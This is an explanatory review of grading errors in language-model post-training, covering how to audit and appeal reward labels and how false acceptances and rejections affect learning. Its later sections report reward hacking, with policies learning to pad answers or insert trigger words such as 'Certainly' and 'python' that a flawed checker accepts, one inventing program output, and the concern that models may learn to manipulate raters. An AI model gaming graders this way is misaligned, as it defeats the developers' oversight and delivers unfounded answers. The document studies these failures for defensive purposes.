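# Appeals and second review for AI reward labels when the graders make mistakes

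## From a grade to trained behaviour: the steps and the people involved

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge from predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Developers then train them to answer questions and carry out tasks in a second phase called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader judges them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the well-graded ones more likely. The grader may be a paid rater, a user clicking a thumbs-up button, another language model, or a short program that compares an answer with a key. The recorded grade is called the reward label, and the model in training is called the policy, a general term for any rule that picks what to do next.

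All of these graders make mistakes. Raters skim, programs reject right answers in an unexpected format, and judging models sometimes pass answers with no substance. The training algorithm gives a mistaken grade the same weight as a correct one. People can often appeal a mistaken decision by a welfare office or an online platform. An appeal procedure for reward labels would similarly let an interested party contest a grade, and the developer would correct the label if the objection held up. Whether this would improve a model depends first on how a grade reaches the model.

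### Training on comparisons

The older of the two main routes is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps. First, developers train the model on sample questions and answers so that it replies in the right form. Next, raters compare two answers to the same prompt and record which is better, and the developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. Finally, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to produce answers that score highly.

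The reward model rests on a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. Write c for the score of the answer the rater chose and r for the score of the one the rater turned down. The predicted probability of that choice is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − r))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The worse a label fits the current scores, the more training changes them. If the reward model already scores the better answer two points higher, a correct label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. A reversed label pushes them together with a strength of 0.88, so cancelling it takes about seven correct labels on similar pairs.

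Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and may itself be wrong. A grader who gets one comparison wrong therefore makes two errors, rejecting the better answer and favouring the worse one.

### Checking answers directly

For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with a checker, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, the checker marks each one 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each mark with the rest of the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of checker errors, gives the usual formula. An answer's "advantage" is its mark minus the group's average mark, divided by the standard deviation of the group's marks. Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage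 is positive and less likely if it is negative.

To calculate the effect of a wrong mark, suppose one question has eight answers. A and B are good, and the other six, including C, are bad.

| Marks given | A (good) | B (good) | C (bad) | Each other bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| B wrongly rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| C wrongly accepted | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

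When the checker wrongly rejects B, training makes a good answer less likely, along with the bad ones. When it wrongly accepts C, training reinforces a bad answer as strongly as the two good ones. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This happens, for example, when the checker wrongly rejects the only good answer in a group.

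The two routes offer different opportunities to challenge a grade. A human comparison affects the policy indirectly, by helping to train a reward model that then scores large numbers of answers no person reads. But the comparison first spends time in a dataset, where someone could query it before any model learns from it. Lambert describes vendors delivering preference data in weekly batches, under contracts that typically run for six weeks. In direct checking, the grade usually takes effect within about one training step. Gupta and Joshi stress that reinforcement learning optimises for what the checker rewards, regardless of what its designer intended, so the checker's errors end up in the policy's behaviour.

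### Kinds of mistake, and cases where there is none

A false rejection is a good answer graded as bad. For example, if the answer key has "1/2" and the policy writes "0.5", a checker that looks for an exact text match fails it. A false acceptance is a bad answer graded as good. Gupta and Joshi cite judging models that approve a response consisting of a single colon. Both definitions assume the developer has decided what "good" means. If the aim is sound reasoning, accepting a correct final answer reached through faulty steps is also a false acceptance.

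Either kind of mistake can be random or systematic. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is good, as when a rater means to pick the left-hand answer but clicks on the right-hand one. For random errors, *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) combines the two error rates into one number, J, which measures how much of the true signal the grader passes on. A systematic error is tied to some other feature of the answer, as when a rater prefers the longer reply regardless of its content. Some systematic false acceptances, probably including those triggered by the lone colon, are also exploitable, meaning that the policy can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

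Experiments often imitate grader error by flipping labels at random, with new flips on each pass through the data. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) contrasts this with repeated errors, such as when a weak set of program tests passes the same wrong solution every time. Correcting a random error doesn't help find others, whereas correcting the "0.5" case casts doubt on every decimal answer that the same checker compared with a fraction. A single appeal can therefore expose a whole class of bad labels if somebody follows it up.

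Sometimes two graders disagree and neither is wrong. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One reply hopes that the user's faith will bring strength, another observes that healing takes time, and people will differ over which they prefer. In the paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries, participants chose among replies written to reflect different values, and preferences varied widely within every country. When someone appeals a label that reflects this kind of preference, the reviewer has no error to correct and can only replace the rater's taste with another.

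In practice, this honest disagreement is hard to tell from error. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call human feedback noisy, subjective and heterogeneous, but only "noisy" describes a mistake. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a study of how to monitor preference raters, states that one can never be certain a particular label is mistaken. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), who built the large public set of human comparisons described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* at the chip company NVIDIA, discard items on which their raters remain far apart. They explain that either the task was too subjective or some raters missed something important. Their filter removes items of both kinds, whereas an appeal would at least require someone to say which explanation applied.

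### Two judgements that someone might contest

A complaint that "the grade was wrong" can refer to the grade that a rater or checker gives the model's answer. It can also refer to a reviewer's or client's judgement of the rater's work, which may decide whether the rater gets paid or keeps the job.

The second level exists partly because *How Humans Help LLMs* considers it nearly impossible to judge an individual rater by the finished model, since developers pool each rater's labels with those of many others and often with machine-made labels. Companies therefore have an expert check a rater's labels, or test whether the rater's judgements are consistent with each other. These checks are also judgements and have their own weaknesses. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025) describes a project on conversations whose answers had to come from selected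 paragraphs. An internal team paid by the hour did most of the reviewing, while external annotators were paid per conversation. The internal reviewers also produced conversations, and the study acknowledges that they may have preferred their own. On commercial platforms, the client often judges the work. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that clients accept or reject tasks in seemingly arbitrary ways, and recommends mediation when worker and client disagree.

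A mistake can be corrected at the level of the worker without being corrected at the level of the training data, and vice versa. A worker may win back the pay for a rejected batch while the client still leaves the labels out of the training data, so the appeal helps the worker but doesn't affect the model. A developer may also correct a thousand labels without telling the people who made them. Evidence that appeals work at one level is therefore only indirect evidence about the other.

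Some crowdworkers do make reward labels for AI. For its early work on RLHF, Anthropic mainly hired US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later recruited on the freelancing site Upwork. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, the company picked the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement or other direct measures of label quality. For Claude 3, it said it used several data work platforms, where workers' tasks include selecting preferred model outputs, and it said much the same for Claude 4. Wang and colleagues used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, whom the contractors Scale AI and Translated recruited and managed. A worker whose task a client rejects may therefore be a grader whose label trains a model, although many crowdwork tasks have nothing to do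 with AI.

Ride-hailing drivers and social media users are further removed from this process. They are also subject to fallible ratings, and some of them can appeal, but the decision is whether a driver keeps an account or a post stays up, and no language model learns its answers from it. As analogies, these cases can show how people use an appeal procedure and how reviewers respond, but not how a corrected label affects training.

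### Appeals, second reviews, audits and repeated labels

An appeal is an interested party's request to reconsider a particular grade. It normally leads to a second review, which is any fresh judgement of an answer that already has a grade. Second reviews can also start without an appeal. In *Cheems* (2025), a project that built Chinese-language data for reward models, they started when annotators disagreed. The project assigned each prompt to two annotators who could not see each other's work. When they differed, they discussed the case under the written guidelines, and serious disagreements went to the data teams and finally to the algorithm developers.

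Project leads for *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training safety filters, audited a random 15% of completed items. They judged each item again and sent the corrections to the annotators with short explanations.

Collecting several labels from the start differs from all of these because it happens before there is a settled grade to dispute. Wang and colleagues had three to five people judge each pair independently on a scale from −3 to 3. They kept the three scores that agreed best, dropped the pair if those scores differed by more than two points, and otherwise averaged them. This works well against occasional slips, since two careful raters outweigh a careless one, but it does little about a shared bias. If raters in general favour long answers, asking five of them repeats the mistake and makes the label look more certain.

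Auditing a random sample of grades gives an estimate of how often the grader errs overall. Appeals can't provide this because they come only from people who know how to file one and think it worth the trouble. *Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey of 519 social media users in which 230 had appealed a moderation decision and 245 had not, some because they did not know how and some because they expected no reply. Drawing on Australian administrative law, the paper argues that appeals give redress to individuals but may leave hidden systemic faults, which an auditing programme may be better suited to address.

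Appeals of reward labels have a further gap, because when direct checking accepts a wrong answer, no one has a reason to appeal. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows mathematically that what a developer can observe during such training is generally not enough to detect these errors, and that added audit feedback about correctness can be used to reduce them. Comparisons leave a little more room for appeals, because whenever a grader prefers the wrong answer, the better one is wrongly rejected, and someone could appeal on its behalf.

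### Where the comparison with workers breaks down

A worker who contests a rejection usually knows something the reviewer does not, for instance that the instructions were ambiguous or that the link in the task was dead. The worker also bears the loss, so has a reason to appeal a wrong judgement and, if appealing takes effort, a reason not to appeal a correct one. Much of the thinking about appeals assumes there is such a person. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 submissions to an Australian government consultation on AI ethics and found disagreement about what contestability is, but agreement that its purpose is to protect individuals. The purpose of an appeal against a reward label is instead to get the label right.

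A policy fits the worker's role badly because it loses no wages when a checker fails its answer. Training instead makes that answer less likely. Lyons and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish recourse from appeal. A person seeking "recourse", in its narrow sense, accepts the decision and asks what they could change to get a different one, whereas a person appealing argues that the decision itself may be wrong. Reinforcement learning is entirely recourse, because it changes the policy's answers until the grader passes them, whether or not the grader was right.

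Training on mistaken grades also makes the policy a less reliable source of evidence about those grades. After enough of it, the policy's answers, and any arguments it produces for them, will lean towards whatever the grader rewarded. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) notes the concern that a system trained on human feedback may learn to manipulate the people who give it, or to exploit errors in their judgement. If winning an appeal raises the reward, training reinforces persuading the reviewer as much as being right. The risk is smallest where the reviewer can check the objection without relying on the policy, as when the objection is that 0.5 equals 1/2 rather than merely that an essay deserved a higher mark.

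## Measuring how often graders are wrong, and in which direction

Whether an appeal procedure is worth building depends on how many grades are wrong and whether most of the mistakes are false rejections or false acceptances. Someone may contest a false rejection, but false acceptances usually go unchallenged. Appeals can't supply these figures, so the developer has to check a random sample of grades.

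### Regrading a random sample

The developer randomly samples answers that the policy produced and the grader graded. Better-informed judges, such as specialists or people with more time or an answer key that the original grader lacked, then grade each answer again. They don't see the original grade, because someone who has just read "incorrect" may go looking for a fault. The developer uses their verdicts as the reference for checking the original grades.

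The false rejection rate is the number of good answers the grader rejected, divided by the number of all good answers. The false acceptance rate is the number of bad answers it accepted, divided by the number of all bad answers. The developer calculates both for the whole sample, and again for groups of answers that share a feature such as length, dialect, topic or difficulty. Suppose a judging model has graded 1,000 answers, half of them short and half long:

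| Answers | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | False rejection rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 246 | 54 | 2 | 198 | 18% | 1% |
| Long | 294 | 6 | 38 | 162 | 2% | 19% |
| All | 540 | 60 | 40 | 360 | 10% | 10% |

This grader is strict with short answers and lenient with long ones, so a policy trained on its grades could learn to pad its answers. The grader looks even-handed overall, and J barely differs by length. It is 0.80 for the whole sample, 0.81 for short answers and 0.79 for long ones.

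The false rejection rate is easily confused with the share of rejections that are mistaken. In the table, 60 of the 420 rejections are mistaken, or 14%. If the policy improves until 900 of every 1,000 answers are good, and the grader's two error rates stay the same, the grader will reject 180 answers, of which 90 are good. The share of rejections that are mistaken will then be 50%. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct, and that figure is also a share of rejections.

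Splitting the sample makes the estimates less precise. The 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points for the 60 rejections among 600 good answers, and more than 5 for the 38 acceptances among 200 bad long answers. If only 20 answers are in a particular dialect, they are too few for a useful estimate, so a developer who wants one should sample extra answers in that dialect and give them less weight in the overall figure.

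When a grader compares two answers, one is better, so there is a single error rate, the share of pairs in which the grader chose the worse one. The developer can still check whether the errors favor one kind of answer, such as longer ones, by calculating this rate separately for pairs in which the longer answer was better and pairs in which the shorter one was.

### What such checks have found in automatic graders

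In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) checked the verdicts of three widely used programs that grade mathematical answers. They took 1,000 questions from each of four training datasets and had language models write two answers to each question. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference judge and gave it the correct answers. They compared GPT-4o with human judges on 1,000 of the written answers and found close agreement (0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the answers from their strongest model, more than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right. But the programs rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. On general science questions, they rejected more than 40% of the right answers.

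Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested such checkers without a judge by taking answers known to be right and rewriting them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Any rejection of such a rewrite is a mistake. Across 307,420 verdicts, four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of the four were the same software library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With one of those settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures.

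Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. One checker gave no verdict on 13% of the equivalent answers but was right about every one it did judge. A developer who counted those crashes as rejections would try to fix the checker's mathematics when the fault was in how it read the text. Xin's percentages show which kinds of rewrite checkers fail on, but they don't estimate how often checkers misgrade answers in training, because policies produce some kinds of rewrite more often than others.

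Gupta and Joshi collect error rates for other graders:

| Grader | Material | Good answers rejected | Bad answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500, a set of competition problems | 10.4% | 0% |
| Judging model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics | Mathematics, with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Weak judging model | Items on a medical marking scheme | 6.8% | 10.3% |
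| Weak judging model | Items on a science marking scheme | 4.4% | 19.8% |

Judging models tend to accept too much, but the reward model in the third row tends to reject too much. Unit tests, which run a program and check its output, also tend to accept too much because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail. The original tests for MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, passed 15.3% of a base model's programs that a longer set of tests failed. However, when language models wrote extra tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of the new tests were defective and rejected a solution known to be correct. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

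A random sample can also miss the errors that matter most. In experiments the survey cites, researchers gave judging models answers consisting of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Both models date from 2024, and newer judges may do better. A policy rarely writes such answers before training has rewarded them, so a sample of its ordinary answers would contain few or none. The developer has to make them up and test the grader on them separately.

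### Why no single rate describes a grader

One of Xin's checkers treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the right answer is 10,000. Its false acceptance rate on answers that were off by one averaged 16%, but the rate was 0% for answers below 10,000 and 100% for those at or above it.

Difficulty has a similar effect on judging models. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge each other's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, without an answer key. The judges rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, they rejected 0.6% of the correct answers in the easiest quarter and 49.0% in the hardest. Zhou and colleagues found that a judge often solves the problem itself and compares results, so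 when it makes a mistake, it rejects a correct answer. On hard problems, 39.1% of the mistaken rejections contained such an error.

The false acceptance rate depended mainly on which model had written the answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 32% of the wrong mathematical answers from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 83% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so J for the stronger model's answers can't have been higher than 0.17. Zhou and colleagues explain that weak models contradict themselves or make obvious slips, while strong models make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

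A policy also gets stronger during training, so a grader that did well on its early answers may do badly on its later ones. This is an extrapolation, because Zhou and colleagues compared different finished models and did not follow one through training. Gupta and Joshi call it a hypothesis for graders that have an answer key, though even for those graders it has some support, since Huang and colleagues found that rule-based checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. The developer can't count on noticing the change from the training record, because Moya and colleagues showed that the record generally can't reveal accepted errors. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training.

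### When the reference is wrong

The main objection to all of these measurements is that the reference judgement may be wrong. In the MBPP case, the reference was a longer set of tests. Someone inspected the programs that passed the original tests but failed the longer ones, and found that about half were correct.

Answer keys contain mistakes as well. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, are wrong, as are about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of human judgements on steps of mathematical reasoning. In *Aryabhata 2*, Rastogi, Singh and colleagues (2026) found incorrect keys in the question bank of PhysicsWallah, an Indian company that prepares students for entrance exams. They had one model solve each of 1.36 million questions and another compare its result with the key. The first attempt matched the key for about 80%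 of questions. Four more attempts at the rest confirmed another 8% of the total, and sixteen attempts at those still unmatched confirmed 4%. They discarded the others, which left 1.25 million questions.

Some of the discarded 8% of questions probably had correct keys but were too hard for the model, so the figure doesn't estimate how many keys were wrong. Repeated attempts can also confirm a wrong key, because a single match is enough. A model guessing at random among four options would have a 99% chance of matching any given key, right or wrong, at least once in sixteen attempts. Even so, the procedure may well give a cleaner training set.

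The reference judge's mistakes also distort the measured rates. Suppose a grader is perfect, and a sample has 600 good and 400 bad answers, but the reference judge gets 5% of each wrong. The judge will call 590 answers good, including 20 bad ones that the grader rightly rejected, so the grader will appear to have a false rejection rate of 3.4%. The judge will call 410 answers bad, including 30 good ones that the grader rightly accepted, so the apparent false acceptance rate will be 7.3%. If the judge instead shares the grader's mistakes, as judging models often do, those mistakes aren't counted and the grader looks better than it is. The developer should therefore have a third, better-informed judge review the cases where the grader and reference judge disagree, and some of those where they agree.

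### Raters who contradict themselves

A trustworthy reference is harder to get for human preferences. Several recent studies have measured whether raters are consistent, which is easier. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for near-duplicates in two public datasets with ratings from 0 to 100, PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. They counted a rater as inconsistent when the rater scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart.

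In PRISM, raters were inconsistent on 136 of 683 pairs, or 20%, but the median rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. The more consistent raters must therefore have supplied most of the pairs. Some items were identical, and one person rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues think such a rater has no preference to report and enters a number because the task requires one.

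The rate in PluriHarms was 36% of 673 observations, but this overstates the problem. The observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged one prompt more harmful in four of those pairs, so the scores should have differed. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

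These inconsistencies did not average out. Raters who were more consistent than the median gave harm scores 13 points higher, and dropping the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, because someone who rates everything at 95 is perfectly consistent, and raters who score near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

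*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 39% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, may be mislabelled. The estimate comes from an algorithm called Cleanlab, which flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples without any person regrading them. Cleanlab trains a model on part of the data and flags labels in the rest that contradict the model's predictions.

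Another weakness of the estimate is that HH-RLHF records which of two answers won, whereas Pan and colleagues treat each answer as a separate sample. A good answer that lost to a slightly better one will look mislabelled to a model given only that answer, even if the rater chose correctly. Consistent with this, the algorithm flagged 48% of SHP, which is also built from comparisons, but only 1% to 6% of three datasets that score each answer separately. The 39% is therefore weak evidence of how often Anthropic's raters were wrong, and the flagged labels are more useful as a list to regrade.

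Consistency checks would also miss a mistake that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose an audit for one possible cause, a change in the raters' state of mind. They suspect that people who read distressing material for hours come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If a fifth of labels come from raters in this state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the share of all labels favoring that reply rises by 3 points, however many labels the developer collects. Testing the model against labels from other raters won't reveal the shift if those raters work under the same conditions.

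This is still a hypothesis, with no results yet. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using time stamps to check whether preferences drift within a session, and whether they move with the share of sensitive prompts a rater has recently seen, after controlling for changes in topic, model and instructions. Finding no such drift would weaken the hypothesis. Companies hold most of the necessary records, and they could run a cheaper version of the test by adding time on shift to the features in a blind regrade, as long as the reference judges are rested.

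### Separating inconsistency, disagreement and error

Grader and reference can also differ without either being wrong. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model from survey research to sort out what a mismatch means. They write a label as

label = true value + item difficulty + rater's tendency + momentary noise

An ambiguous item misleads even careful people. A lasting trait in a rater, such as a lack of medical knowledge, produces the same mistake every time, while momentary noise, such as tiredness, makes one person answer the same question differently on different days. Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which the true value differs from person to person, where raters can still make mistakes, but only by their own standard.

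In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, giving a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without names attached, and said which made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had given it still stood by their reason.

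One item pairs the statement that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the claim that it can cost as much as $5. One annotator labelled this a contradiction but later withdrew the label, presumably after seeing that a low minimum doesn't rule out a high maximum. Two of the other three annotators thought the label was reasonable, so a vote among them would have kept it, although it was an error under the researchers' rule.

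The annotators withdrew 129 (15%) of the 878 different labels on the 500 items. Agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the items still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each. Much of the disagreement was therefore legitimate, although the researchers had deliberately chosen contested items. They also tried to find the errors automatically. Established detection methods, which look for labels that are hard for a trained model to fit, did much worse than GPT-4, and GPT-4 did worse than people, which is another reason for caution about the 39%.

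A developer can apply the same steps to a sample of reward labels. Asking the original raters to grade some items again weeks later, without seeing their earlier grades, measures inconsistency. Having several people grade the same item independently measures disagreement. The developer can then show them each other's reasons and ask whether they stand by their own, which identifies the errors they can recognise. Finding mistakes they all share still requires a judge with better evidence. This work took Weber-Genzel's annotators about 20 minutes per item in total, which is practical for a sample but not for a whole dataset. If informed people still disagree about some items, the developer should report the share of those items separately and leave those items out of the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

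## Predicting what each kind of grading error does to the model

A developer who knows a grader's false acceptance and false rejection rates can predict their effect on training with a short calculation, but only if the errors are random. Systematic errors at the same rates can do far more damage than random errors, or almost no damage.

### How random errors weaken the signal

Call the false acceptance rate a and the false rejection rate b. A bad answer passes with probability a, and a good answer passes with probability 1 − b. If t is the true grade (1 for a good answer, 0 for a bad one), both cases fit one formula:

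expected grade = a + (1 − a − b) × t

In direct checking, the algorithm subtracts the group's average grade from each answer's grade. That average also contains a, so a cancels and leaves

(1 − a − b) × (t − share of good answers in the group)

Random grading errors multiply the signal a perfect grader would give by J = 1 − a − b, where a is the share of bad answers the grader accepts and b is the share of good answers it rejects. Suppose a grader accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones, and half of a group is good. Good answers then receive an average reward of 0.9, bad ones 0.2 and the whole group 0.55. The average good answer is 0.35 above the group average. A perfect grader would put it 0.5 above, so the errors leave 70% of the true signal.

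Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, because random errors also change the spread of the grades. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proposes a training correction for known error rates. The correction is exact when the algorithm only subtracts the average and approximate when it also divides by the standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues worked out how J affects a whole training run. If J is above zero, bad answers become steadily rarer, and the model eventually gets as good as it would have with a perfect grader, though at a J of 0.5 this takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is zero, the model drifts without improving. If J is below zero, bad answers become more common until they dominate. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. Before training, the model solved about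 12.8% of the 594 validation problems.

| J | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the theory in every row. But training stopped after two passes through the data, while the noisy runs were still behind, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have caught up.

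The two runs with a J of 0.3 ended 1.4 points apart, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false acceptances tend to do more harm than false rejections. The model's low starting accuracy may explain part of the gap. When 12.8% of answers are good and each group has eight answers, a good answer's advantage exceeds a bad one's by 0.75 on average if all the errors are false rejections, and by 0.60 if they are all false acceptances. If 87.2% of the answers were good, the two figures would be swapped. Random false acceptances should therefore slow a model more than random false rejections when the model is weak, and less when it is strong.

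The prediction that noise only slows training also assumes that nothing limits how far the model moves from its starting point. Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from that point. Training then settles where the effect of the grades balances the penalty. Rad and colleagues show that this balance depends on J, so noise lowers the final accuracy however long training lasts. According to Gupta and Joshi, the experiments in *Noise-corrected GRPO* used such a penalty and a fixed number of passes, and random flips lowered results by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Those experiments also left out clipping, a standard limit on the size of each update. Restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

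### How much random error models tolerate

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate grading errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems with four answers to each, and reversed the grades of all four answers for a randomly chosen share of the problems. When they reversed the grades for 40% of problems, J was only 0.2, yet the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%. The comparable score with no grades reversed was 75.9%. At 50%, where J is zero, training failed.

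Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, did much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the grades on 30% of problems. J is 0.4 at that rate, so the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

Lv and colleagues suspected that Qwen already had the knowledge to solve the problems and that training mostly brought out good reasoning habits. To test this, they stopped checking answers and rewarded phrases such as "we know that". The model still peaked at 70.2%, though it later got worse because it kept re-examining finished solutions until it ran out of space. Since a reward that ignores correctness can bring a model to 70%, a score of 72% under noisy grades is weak evidence of how well models learn from such grades.

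The test itself may also be compromised. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model, can complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems word for word when given the first 60% of each, while Llama-3.1-8B can complete 3.8%. The Qwen model had probably seen many of the problems before. In another experiment the survey cites, entirely random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, but most of this gain disappeared on problems from a newer competition. Researchers still disagree about the cause.

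Newer experiments on programming had more modest results. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on the MBPP programming tasks and reversed the test results of whole groups. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 point, reversing 30% lowered it by about 2, and the score dropped markedly from 40%. They had only 90 validation problems, and the uncertainty at 20% ranges from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

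Plesner and colleagues also compared ways to distribute the same amount of error. Reversing every grade in 10% of groups left the final score at 88.3%, against 88.4% without noise, but reversing 10% of individual grades lowered it to 86.3%. Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it, but the nine intact groups outweigh the reversed one. Reversing individual grades at the same rate puts at least one wrong grade in 57% of groups of eight. Lv and colleagues had assumed that errors on single answers would hardly matter and did not test them. Plesner and colleagues ran the individual-answer condition only twice, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but GLM4 9B, a model from another company, showed a similar difference.

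All of these experiments used randomly drawn errors. Zhu and Kang (2026) studied wrong answer keys instead in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They re-examined data behind earlier claims that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys, and found correct keys mixed in. After they removed the correct keys, training on wrong keys left mathematics accuracy 8–10% lower than training on right ones. Human annotation errors in a set of database queries lowered accuracy by 5–12%.

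Gupta and Joshi explain that the wrong keys in mathematics were wrong answers the model tends to give. Such a key rejects every right answer and accepts a common wrong one each time the question comes up. J is below zero on these questions, so the theory predicts that the model will get steadily worse at them. The loss on the test problems was smaller, about 1.5 points when 10% of keys were wrong and 9.8 when all were. One possible reason is that much of the mistake a wrong key teaches on one question doesn't carry over to others.

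### Errors the policy can learn to cause

The derivation of J assumed that *a* was the same for every answer in the group, so that subtracting the average removed it. A systematic error breaks this assumption. For example, with the earlier judging model that was lenient with long answers, padding a bad answer raises its expected grade from 0.01 to 0.19. The algorithm therefore reinforces the padding, even though J is about the same for both lengths.

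In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise perfect checker. The task was decimal arithmetic, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so they always knew the right answer. They trained two models for 500 steps with each kind of error, then tested them on 500 new questions with an exact checker.

| Planted fault | Qwen3-1.7B, correct | OLMo3-7B, correct |
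|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

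The formatting fault did almost no lasting harm because the models learned to avoid the mark. The models learned to exploit each of the last three faults by producing answers the checker would accept, until nearly every answer passed and the grades no longer separated good work from bad.

The two trigger words had different effects because they led models to answer differently. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the sum as before, so it stopped improving but kept most of its skill. A model rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and invented the program's output.

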